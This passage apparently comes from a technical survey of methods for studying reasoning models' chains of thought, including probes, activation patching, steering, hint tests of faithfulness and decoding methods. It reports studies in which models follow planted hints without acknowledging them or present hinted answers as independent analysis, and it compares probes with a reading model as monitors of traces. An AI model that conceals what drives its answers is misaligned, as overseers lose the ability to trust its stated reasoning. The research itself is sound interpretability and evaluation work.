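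On MMLU, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before Gemini could. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between the rates at which the probe and Gemini improved. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was much weaker for gpt-oss, which had mismatches of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

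They call the MMLU traces "performative", which may be too strong, since a model could have a likely answer early and still use the remaining steps to check it. But stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond with similar accuracy, so most of the checking on MMLU did not change the answer. Among R1 and its distilled versions, the answer was also predictable earlier in larger models, which is another reason to match the difficulty of the questions to the model.

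A probe can also predict whether an answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces from five distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then trained probes to judge the intermediate answer in each part. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the kind of problem each probe was trained on, AUC was generally above 0.7, and above 0.9 for the distilled 32B model on AIME. Using a probe to stop the model early saved up to 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy.

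These probes did not transfer well between subjects. For the distilled Llama 8B, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUC of 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.56 on logic problems. Poor transfer explains only part of that drop, since even a probe trained on logic problems reached just 0.67 on them.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned something that correlates with the label, such as how easy the problem is.

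### Probes against models that read the trace

Probes are worth using only if they reveal something that a careful reader of the trace would miss. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks to test whether they do, eight with Qwen3-32B and one with Gemma 3 27B. They compared several kinds of probe with GPT-5.2, which read the text, and with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. They also tested each method on unfamiliar material, for example by training it on ethical dilemmas and testing it on questions about everyday physics.

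For most tasks the score was the share of positive cases a method caught, multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly rejected. Guessing at random gives 0.25, and answering "yes" every time gives 0.

In one task, the method predicts from part of a trace whether Qwen will stop thinking within 100 tokens. Ivanova and colleagues generated 50 continuations from each point and kept only the points where at least 45 agreed. They also balanced the examples by length, so that a method couldn't succeed by relying only on how long the trace already was. Every kind of probe had an AUC above 0.90 on unfamiliar material. GPT-5.2 predicted that Qwen would stop in nearly every case and did worse than guessing.

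In another task, the prompt mentions that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer, always the correct one. The method has to distinguish cases where Qwen followed the professor from cases where it would have given that answer anyway. On familiar material, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 and the best probe 0.66. On unfamiliar material, GPT-5.2 fell to 0.46 without examples, and the attention probe scored highest at 0.67, though that test used only 20 questions.

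Probes or the word-frequency classifier beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks, but they had much more training data. The probes for the stopping task learned from about 46,000 examples, while GPT-5.2 got a handful at most. Ivanova and colleagues don't claim that probes are better in general, and they tried only one reader model with a few prompts. On some tasks, no method worked. In a test of whether Qwen was agreeing with a user just to please them, a linear probe scored 0.81 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.83 on familiar material, but both fell to chance on unfamiliar material.

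The word-frequency classifier weakens the case for needing weights, because it was one of the better methods on average and used only the text of the trace. Some of what GPT-5.2 missed was therefore in the trace's wording. The case for activations is stronger in the Gemma task, which was to predict whether the model would use a command to delete itself after being told repeatedly that its answers were wrong. Linear probes clearly beat every text-only method on this task. But the AUCs of the probes and of GPT-5.2's confidence ratings were similar, so much of the difference came from the threshold each method used to separate yes from no.

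### Replacing activations

To test whether a model uses a written step, an experimenter can replace the activations at that step with those from another run, a method known as activation patching. For the apples problem it works like this:

1. Run the model on the original problem and keep the trace, including "23 − 20 = 3".
2. Run it on a version with 24 apples, so that it writes "24 − 20 = 4", and save the activations at the 4.
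3. Run the original again, but at one layer put the saved activations in place of those at the 3.
4. Let the model continue, and see which answer it chooses.

The text still contains a 3, and the question still has 23 apples. If the model now outputs 10, its answer depended on the activations at the written step. If it still outputs 9, it may have calculated the answer from the question, or used the 3 from a layer that the experimenter didn't change. If it outputs 27, the replacement probably disrupted the calculation.

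In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) were early to apply activation patching to chains of thought, using Llama 2 7B. Their problems used invented categories so that the model couldn't rely on memorised facts. For example, if tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, is Max bright? They divided each trace into ten small tasks, such as choosing which statement to use next, copying it or drawing a conclusion, and scored how much each of the model's 1,024 attention heads contributed.

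Different kinds of task used heavily overlapping groups of attention heads, although the researchers had expected the groups to be distinct. About 400 heads were enough to keep more than 90% of the original accuracy. The heads that wrote the answer all appeared from the 16th layer onwards, about halfway through the model. They collected the answer from several places at once, including the question, the trace so far and the worked examples in the prompt. Because Llama 2 used other sources as well as its trace, experiments are harder to interpret. When an experimenter blocks one route, another may take over.

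Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) made almost exactly the replacement described for the apples problem in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* They gave Qwen3-4B lists of facts about invented words and asked questions that took two to six lookups. The model solved 224 of the 250 problems in the required format. For each step, they wrote a second version of the problem in which that step had a different result, and worked out in advance what the final answer should become.

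| Change to Qwen3-4B | Answer changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Replace activations at the written step (layer 8) | 76.9% |
| Put the same activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Replace activations at the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Replace activations after the model has answered | 0% |
| Edit the text of the written step | 88.2% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen3-4B usually relies on the steps it writes, at least on simple lookups. The effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36, probably because the representations of later tokens already contained the information they needed from the step.

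Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates faithfulness by about 11 points, but some of that gap may come from the replacement method. A replacement at layer 8 leaves the original word in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it, whereas an edit changes the word at every layer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also had to cut some replacements short because the two words had different numbers of tokens.

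The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps much less. Its rate was 54.8% overall and fell from 68.4% on problems with two lookups to 29.7% on problems with six. A result for one model size may not hold for another, even within the same family.

Experimenters can also copy activations from a run with a chain of thought into a run without one. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B on simple word problems. They took *M*, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the best alternative, and calculated how much of the difference the copied activations recovered:

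Recovery = (*M* with copied activations − *M* direct) / (*M* with chain of thought − *M* direct)

A value of 0 means copying did nothing, and 1 means it fully closed the gap. Copying activations from one attention head at a time had no meaningful effect, but copying them from a selected group of heads together moved the output towards the chain-of-thought result. Activations from a different problem also helped, though less. Those can't have carried the right numbers, so some of the effect may come from making the model more likely to give a number.

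This kind of search is slow, even with a model this small. Testing one token position took about 30 seconds on a single workstation GPU, so a 200-token trace would take about 1.6 hours and a 10,000-token trace more than three days.

### Which sentences steer the answer

For long traces, sentences are a more practical unit of analysis than tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 traces from the distilled R1 model based on Qwen 14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten difficult mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

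To measure a sentence's importance, they generated 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. In the first set, the model wrote a new sentence in its place, and they kept only the continuations where the new sentence had a different meaning. Then they compared the final answers using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

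Importance = Σ *p*(*a*) log [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)]

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of continuations ending in answer *a* without the original sentence, and *q*(*a*) is the share with it.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had the most influence, and those that carried out calculations had less. But when the model had to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations appeared most important. This is probably because a calculation often follows almost automatically from the plan, so if the experimenter removes the calculation and lets the model continue, the model does it again.

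One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. In its 13th sentence, it switched to converting the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer, 19. The share of correct continuations fell from the 6th sentence to the 12th, then rose sharply at the 13th. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this turning point, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

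This method only requires a model that can continue a supplied text, but Bogdan and colleagues also did two analyses that needed the weights. They found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, again mostly those about planning, doubt or checking. Switching off 512 of these heads, out of 1,920, cut accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%. Switching off 512 other heads, matched by layer as far as possible, cut it to 37.3%. The difference between the two sets was small when only 256 heads were switched off.

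They also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results correlated only weakly with those from the continuations, at 0.20 on average. They used only problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a single sentence can easily change the answer. Planning sentences may matter less on problems that the model nearly always gets right.

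### Steering and sparse autoencoders

Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction while the model writes:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The vector *v* is a direction associated with some behavior, and α sets the strength. One way to find *v* is to subtract average activations in one condition from those in another, much as Zhu and colleagues did with Qwen3's thinking switch. But that requires the experimenter to choose the behavior in advance.

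A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without being told what to find. In a common version, it turns each activation vector into a much longer list of features, *f*, and then tries to rebuild the original vector from them:

*f* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*), *ĥ* = *Vf* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λΣ*fᵢ*, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. Each feature has its own direction, which an experimenter can use for steering. Researchers name features by looking at the passages where they are most active, so a label such as "backtracking" is an interpretation.

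Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced two sparse autoencoders for the full DeepSeek-R1, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Because of R1's size, Goodfire also published databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly. Some features correspond to behavior typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking. Goodfire used a division feature to change the operation R1 performed when asked for 1024 times 2, and an "answer quickly" feature to shorten its thinking.

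Steering R1 from the first token of the trace failed, but steering worked after R1 had written its usual opening, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that R1 treats the opening almost as part of the prompt. With some features, steering too strongly made R1 return to its original behavior, and steering even more strongly made it incoherent. Goodfire thinks R1 may detect that something is wrong and correct for it, but had not studied this systematically. An experimenter who tried only one strength, starting at the first token, could wrongly conclude that a feature has no effect.

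### The hint test for faithfulness

In the most common test of faithfulness, the experimenter asks a question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should acknowledge that. This test doesn't require access to the model's activations.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models described as open-weight, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Five types of hint appealed to a Stanford professor, appealed to an answer the model had supposedly given before, put an answer key in the question's metadata, revealed what the automatic grader expected, or claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers. A sixth type moved the target answer to position A, but Young left it out of the main comparison because it had no hint text for a trace to mention.

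In 41,832 runs, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times with the five written hints. Claude Sonnet 4 read the traces and judged that 69.7% acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. The rate was 35.5% for the hint about a supposed earlier answer, 53.9% for the professor hint and 79.4% for the unauthorised access hint. Model size explained very little of the variation in this rate. QwQ-32B had a rate of 56.3%, while Olmo 3.1 32B Think, which has about as many parameters, had a rate of 81.0%.

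Young also searched for keywords separately in the traces and in the final answers. About 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. Young describes this as the models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are often very short and leave out most of the reasoning, whether or not it involves a hint. Either way, someone who reads only the final answers will miss most mentions of the hint.

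### Why the rankings are unreliable

A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for 38 phrase patterns. The second used the same patterns and passed any trace without a match to three language models, which voted. The third was Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the percentage of cases that each classifier counted as faithful.

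| Model | Cases | Patterns | Patterns and vote | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 769 | 78.4 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 997 | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 750 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 85.5 | 91.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
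| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 900 | 67.6 | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 732 | 37.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 580 | 70.9 | 80.2 | 56.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 982 | 55.1 | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| **All** | **10,276** | **74.4** | **82.6** | **69.7** |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with patterns and a vote, and seventh with Sonnet. Olmo 3.1 32B Think ranks ninth with the first method and third with the second. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so the rankings could agree closely or hardly at all.

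The disagreement is mostly about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Suppose a model mentions in its trace that the professor suggested B, then analyses the chemistry and writes that it also arrives at B. The pattern search counts this as faithful because the trace mentions the professor. Sonnet tends to count it as unfaithful because the trace presents the answer as the result of independent analysis. For the professor hints, the pattern search and vote counted 883 cases as faithful that Sonnet counted as unfaithful, and only 2 went the other way.

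Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet's reading seems closer to faithfulness as a property of the whole trace, because in every case here the model had given a different answer without the hint. Its claim to have reached B independently is therefore probably misleading. Without human labels, though, we can't tell how often Sonnet applied its standard correctly.

The rankings have another weakness, which a better classifier wouldn't fix. Each model's rate covers only the cases where that model followed a hint, so the models are not compared on the same questions or the same mix of hints. A model that mostly follows the unauthorised-access hint will tend to look more faithful than one that mostly follows a supposed earlier answer. The table supports a few broad conclusions, such as that Seed-1.6-Flash comes last with all three classifiers and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is always in the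 top two, but not fine distinctions among the models in between.

Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. Chen and colleagues reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, about half of Young's 74.8%, but they used subtler hints, a different classifier and possibly another version of the model.

Some researchers also reject the assumption behind the test. Dura and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's argument that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead the model to a line of reasoning that it writes out and then uses. The trace would be incomplete, but its steps would still have produced the answer. A hint test can't distinguish this from a trace that the model ignored, but an experiment that replaces the steps could. Young accessed all 12 models through an online service, so that experiment wasn't possible in the same study. Seed-1.6-Flash is listed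 as an open-weight model, but ByteDance hasn't even disclosed its size.

### Tools, and why a few families dominate

Experimenters can use existing libraries for these methods. Dura and colleagues used TransformerLens, which saves and replaces activations. Another library, nnsight, does similar work on ordinary PyTorch models and can also send experiments to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service that runs large models on shared machines. Researchers can then access the activations of models too large for their own hardware, but only if the service hosts those models.

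Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs, which partly reconstruct how features inside a model led to a particular output. Users can test a graph by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as expected. They can also explore graphs on the website Neuronpedia without writing code. Anthropic demonstrated the library on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which are useful for studying short reasoning but are not reasoning models.

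The library needs transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate what part of a layer does instead of rebuilding its activations. Both work only with the weights they were trained on, so each model needs its own. For Gemma, Anthropic used transcoders from the existing GemmaScope project, and Goodfire has published sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers who choose a less popular model may have to train these components themselves.

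Probes and replacement experiments don't need published features, but they too mostly use a few model families. Bogdan, Zhang, Ivanova, Dura, Bhupatiraju and their colleagues all used Qwen models or distilled models built on Qwen. Researchers could therefore easily mistake a peculiarity of Qwen for a general fact about reasoning.

The few direct comparisons gave mixed results. When Bogdan and colleagues repeated their work on the distilled Llama 8B, planning and doubt again mattered more than calculation. But two findings about attention held for the Qwen model and not for Llama: the heads that focus on particular sentences were more common in late layers, and they focused more sharply than in the corresponding base model. Zhang and colleagues found that correctness was easier to read from the Qwen models. On mathematics, it was generally easier to read even from the 1.5B version than from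 Llama 8B.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) had more success identifying mechanisms. They trained a model on a number puzzle using R1's method and found that switching off as few as three attention heads could stop it from verifying its answers. They found similar components in its base model and in a general DeepSeek-R1 model.

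Findings about what kinds of steps matter therefore seem more likely to carry over to other models than findings about which layer or head is responsible. But the agreement between the distilled Qwen and Llama models is weaker evidence than it looks, because both learned from text generated by R1. Olmo's RL-Zero version would be a better check.

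## Decoding experiments and the access they need

Decoding is the rule that turns next-token probabilities into text. Changing the rule doesn't change the model's weights, but it may lead the model to write out steps where it used to answer directly, or to write a longer or shorter trace. Some decoding experiments need only repeated answers to the same question. Others need a way to give the model a partly written trace, or access to its probabilities or activations.

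A model first gives every token *v* in its vocabulary a score, or logit, *z*ᵥ. The program then uses the temperature *T* to turn these scores into probabilities:

P(*v*) = exp(*z*ᵥ/*T*) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ/*T*)

Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. According to *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on shortening traces, Qwen3's recommended settings for thinking are a temperature of 0.6, *k* = 20 and *p* = 0.95, applied in that order.

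Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.6, they become 73%, 23% and 4%. The first two now add up to 96%, so top-p drops the third, and the program picks between the other two with probabilities of 76% and 24%. With these settings, an experimenter would never see what the model writes after the third token.

### Repeated samples and a vote

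Self-consistency needs the least access. The experimenter samples several traces for one question, extracts the final answer from each and takes the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed this as a replacement for greedy decoding.

Suppose ten traces for the apples problem end in these invented answers:

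9, 27, 9, 10, 9, 27, 29, 9, 27, 10

The correct answer, 9, gets four votes, while 27 gets three, 10 gets two and 29 gets one. The vote is right even though most of the traces are wrong, because the wrong traces are split among three answers. If the model were more likely to reach 27 than 9, the vote would tend to pick 27, and extra samples would make that mistake more likely.

Greedy decoding follows a single trace. The vote instead estimates the total probability of each answer *a* over all the traces *z* that the model might write for question *q*:

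P(*a* | *q*) = Σ P(*z* | *q*) P(*a* | *q*, *z*)

With 40 samples per question, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM 540B and from 60.1% to 78.0% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002. UL2, the only model in the study that outsiders could download, went from 4.1% to 7.3%.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the whole output, adjusted for length. PaLM then scored 74.1%, slightly less than with a plain vote. The two scores were close because the model gave its outputs similar probabilities. An experimenter without access to the probabilities would have lost no accuracy in this case.

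Voting only works if software can tell when two answers are the same, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice options better than essays. It can also take a lot of computation. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, report that raising Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on the 2025 AIME took 511 extra traces per question, which used about 100 million more tokens.

### Cutting or lengthening the trace

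Budget forcing, introduced in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), controls how long a model thinks. To cut a trace short, the program inserts the marker that ends the thinking section, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model then has to answer. To lengthen a trace, the program blocks that marker when the model is about to write it, adds "Wait" and lets the model continue. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it counted again and found three.

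They tested this on s1-32B, which they made by fine-tuning the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on 1,000 questions with traces from a closed Gemini model. Budget forcing raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. Even if no problem went from right to wrong, the paired standard error would be about 4.6 points, so the gain could be luck. On GPQA Diamond the score rose from 56.6% to 59.6%, or six more questions out of 198. The AIME gains levelled off by the sixth time the program blocked the marker, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

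Muennighoff and colleagues also argue that one long trace uses computing better than a vote over many separate traces. In their tests, the original Qwen model did not match s1-32B, even with voting over as many as 64 samples. But only s1-32B had been fine-tuned on the 1,000 reasoning examples, so the comparison mixes the effect of longer thinking with that of fine-tuning.

Budget forcing is probably more useful as a research tool than as a way to raise scores, since it changes the length of a trace without changing the question or the weights. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses two versions. The first replaces the end marker with "Wait" each time it appears, up to the model's maximum of 32,000 tokens. The second adds "Wait" until the trace reaches an exact length, then lets the model answer. This makes it easy to compare traces of equal length, although some of the text will be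 padding that the model would not have written by itself.

The basic method needs only a model that can continue a partly written trace, without access to its probabilities or activations. Some variants need more access. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) makes the end marker more probable as the trace approaches 95% of its budget, so that the model can finish naturally before the program forces it to stop. This requires control over the logits at every step. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces "Wait" with a new token and uses reinforcement learning to train the vector that represents it, which requires access to the weights.

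### Branching on the first token

A base model often answers a question directly when greedy decoding picks each token, but might have written out steps if it had started with a different word. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, use this to get chains of thought without asking for them. Their method, CoT-decoding, works as follows:

1. Give the model the question in a plain "Q: … A:" format, with no worked examples and no instruction to reason.
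2. Find the *k* most probable first tokens of the answer. They use *k* = 10.
3. Start a separate branch with each of these tokens and continue it with greedy decoding.
4. Find the final answer in each branch, for example by taking the last number.
5. At each token of that answer, subtract the probability of the second most probable token from that of the most probable one. The average of these gaps is the branch's confidence, Δ.
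6. Choose the answer from the branch with the highest Δ. Alternatively, add up Δ for all branches that give the same answer, and choose the answer with the highest total.

For an answer with *n* tokens, the confidence is

Δ = (1/*n*) Σ [*p*(most probable token) − *p*(second most probable token)]

The table applies this to the apples problem with *k* = 4. All the probabilities are invented, and each number counts as one token.

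| First token | Its probability | Branch | Top two probabilities at the answer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They | 0.35 | They have **27** apples. | 0.34, 0.28 | 0.06 |
| The | 0.22 | The cafeteria has **29** apples. | 0.31, 0.27 | 0.04 |
| There | 0.14 | There are **27** apples left. | 0.38, 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 23 | 0.03 | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = **9** | 0.96, 0.02 | 0.94 |

Greedy decoding would follow the first branch and answer 27, as would a vote among the four branches. CoT-decoding chooses 9, because the model assigns 9 a high probability once the intermediate 3 is in the text. Adding up Δ for each answer also selects 9, with totals of 0.94 for 9, 0.15 for 27 and 0.04 for 29.

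Wang and Zhou checked the first 100 GSM8K questions by hand and found that the most confident of the ten branches contained a chain of thought 88% of the time. With PaLM 2 Large, choosing the branch by Δ gave 72% accuracy on these questions, greedy decoding gave 44%, and choosing the branch with the highest overall probability gave 37%.

The experiments also included the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model. In the "year parity" task, the model has to say whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year.

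| Task | Base, greedy (%) | Base, CoT-decoding (%) | Instruction-tuned, greedy (%) | Instruction-tuned, CoT-decoding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9 | 25.1 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| MultiArith | 14.3 | 45.7 | 37.8 | 66.5 |
| Year parity | 35.0 | 66.0 | 62.2 | 73.5 |

The base model gained more than the instruction-tuned model on every task, which would be expected if instruction tuning had already made the branches with written steps more probable. The instruction-tuned model still gained because it sometimes answered directly. Ordinary sampling did not help the base model because the samples rarely started with an unusual first token. On GSM8K, top-k sampling scored 4.9%, and a vote over ten samples without a chain-of-thought prompt scored 12.9%.

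CoT-decoding doesn't always beat a prompt. For PaLM 2 Large on GSM8K, it scored 63.2%, while greedy decoding with an instruction to reason scored 75.1%. Combining the instruction with CoT-decoding and summed confidence raised the score to 87.0%, slightly above the 85.3% from an ordinary vote with the same instruction. CoT-decoding also helps less on problems with more steps. When the task was to track whether a coin was still heads up, it raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four.

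Wang and Zhou conclude that base models can reason before anyone prompts or tunes them to do so. Their results support this for short problems. But they used PaLM 2, Mistral and Gemma models, and nobody outside the companies that trained them can check how many worked solutions were in the pretraining data. The "intrinsic" reasoning could therefore come partly from examples much like those an experimenter would put in a prompt. The Olmo 3 base model would be a better subject because its data is public.

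CoT-decoding could in principle run through an interface that returns the most probable first tokens, lets the experimenter start the answer with each one, and returns the top two probabilities at each answer token. All of this is straightforward with downloaded weights.

### Stopping when the model is confident

A program can also use the model's confidence to determine when to stop a trace. Some methods stop when the model seems ready to answer, while others abandon traces that seem to be going badly.

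*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025) introduces DEER, a method of the first kind. When the model writes a word such as "wait", which often comes before a change of approach, the program prompts it for a trial answer. The program then averages the probability of the most likely token at each position of that answer. If the average is above a threshold, the program stops the trace; otherwise the model continues thinking. This requires an interface that continues supplied text and returns token probabilities.

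Fu and colleagues use confidence to abandon unpromising traces during a vote. Their method, DeepConf, scores every token position by the *k* most probable tokens there:

*C* = −(1/*k*) Σ log P(*j*)

A higher score means more confidence, despite the minus sign. When the model gives one token a very high probability, the others have tiny probabilities, and the minus sign turns their large negative logarithms into a high score. With *k* = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a score of about 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.4 give about 0.8.

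DeepConf then averages the scores over a moving window of 2,048 tokens, so that the average of a long trace doesn't hide one bad stretch. For each question, it first completes 16 traces and uses them to set a threshold. The stricter version sets the threshold so that only the most confident 10% of those traces stay above it throughout. DeepConf abandons any later trace as soon as its window average falls below the threshold. It stops sampling when one answer has at least 95% of the confidence-weighted vote, or after 512 traces.

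The table compares the stricter version with an ordinary vote over 512 complete traces. HMMT is the harder student competition, here its 2025 round.

| Model | Test | Ordinary vote (%) | DeepConf (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.8 | 77.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 43.8 |
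| gpt-oss 120B | AIME 2025 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 84.7 |
| gpt-oss 120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 76.2 |

The savings are large only because the ordinary vote uses so many tokens. Even after an 84.7% reduction, gpt-oss used about 1.6 million tokens per AIME problem. DeepSeek-8B, which gained the most accuracy, is a Qwen3-8B model distilled from a later version of R1, so two of the three models belong to the Qwen family.

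A model can also assign high confidence to wrong answers. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues completed all 512 traces, then kept only the 10% with the most confident endings. For gpt-oss, this raised accuracy on AIME from 97.0% to 99.9% but lowered it on HMMT from 92.9% to 88.9%. Settings may also need to change between tasks. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) tested DeepConf on Qwen2.5-0.5B and cut the window to 64 tokens because its problems needed much shorter traces.

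*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) tracks confidence over a trace in the distilled R1 model built on Llama 8B and in an 8B Nemotron model. In correct traces, confidence tended to rise early and stay high. Incorrect traces were longer, and their confidence kept fluctuating. This pattern could help decide when to stop generating, but hard problems produce both longer traces and more mistakes, so the difference may partly reflect question difficulty.

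*DoubtLess* shortens traces by contrastive decoding, which chooses each token by comparing two sets of next-token probabilities. The two sets differed mainly after the answer first appeared in the trace, and most of the removed tokens also came after that point. This fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that many traces on easy questions continue long after the answer has become predictable.

Other methods use the model's activations to decide when to stop. *LYNX* (2025) trains a small probe on the activations at words such as "hmm" and "wait". It then sets the stopping threshold with split conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to keep the rate of premature stops below a level the user chooses. Depending on the settings, the model generated its answers 1.5 to 3.3 times as efficiently, with some loss of accuracy at the faster end. The guarantee assumes that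 new questions resemble the held-out examples. This assumption matters because Zhang and colleagues' correctness probes often did poorly on unfamiliar subjects.

The earliest point to stop a model's thinking is before it starts. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes choosing between thinking and answering directly as a harder version of deciding when to stop. At that point there is no trace from which to judge whether the model needs one.

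### Faster decoding with the same output

Unlike the methods so far, the Uno adapters released with *K2-Horizon* are meant to change how fast the model writes without changing what it writes. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the program can switch on and off. The K2 Team trained adapters for the 0.9B and 7B models while keeping the original weights fixed.

Normally a model runs its whole calculation once for every token. With the adapters on, the model drafts a short block of tokens in one run. A second run, with the original weights, gives the original model's probability *p* for each drafted token. The program accepts each token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *q* is the probability the draft assigned to it. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the block and draws a replacement token with probability proportional to max(*p* − *q*, 0).

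This rule preserves the original probabilities exactly. Suppose the original model would write "3" with probability 0.6 and "4" with probability 0.4, while the draft model has 0.8 and 0.2 (these numbers are also invented). The draft model proposes "3" 80% of the time, and the program accepts it in 0.6/0.8 = 75% of those cases, so "3" appears 60% of the time. The draft model proposes "4" 20% of the time, and the program always accepts it. In the remaining 20% of cases, the program rejects "3" and writes "4" instead, which brings the total for "4" to 40%. In general, accepted proposals contribute min(*p*, *q*) to a token's probability and replacements contribute max(*p* − *q*, 0), which add up to *p*.

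On one H200 graphics card, Uno made the 7B model about 2.2 times as fast with a single request and 1.5 times as fast with 64 requests at once. With a single request, a trace of about 8,000 tokens takes roughly 20 seconds instead of 45. The 0.9B model became only about 1.2 times as fast. Similar methods, known as speculative decoding, usually need a separate draft model with its own memory, while Uno shares most of its weights and its stored results with the main model.

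An experimenter can therefore use Uno to collect traces for K2-Horizon 7B and treat the resulting accuracy as that of the ordinary model. Individual traces will still differ from run to run because sampling is random. The safest way to study activations would be to feed the finished traces through the original weights with the adapters off.

### What closed reasoning models allow

In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* told developers to remove the temperature, top-p and token probability settings from requests unless the reasoning effort was "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support "none", so they always reason and never return probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support it, so an experimenter may be able to get probabilities for these models' direct answers, but not for their traces. The direct-answer probabilities would help with half of a CoT gain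 measurement.

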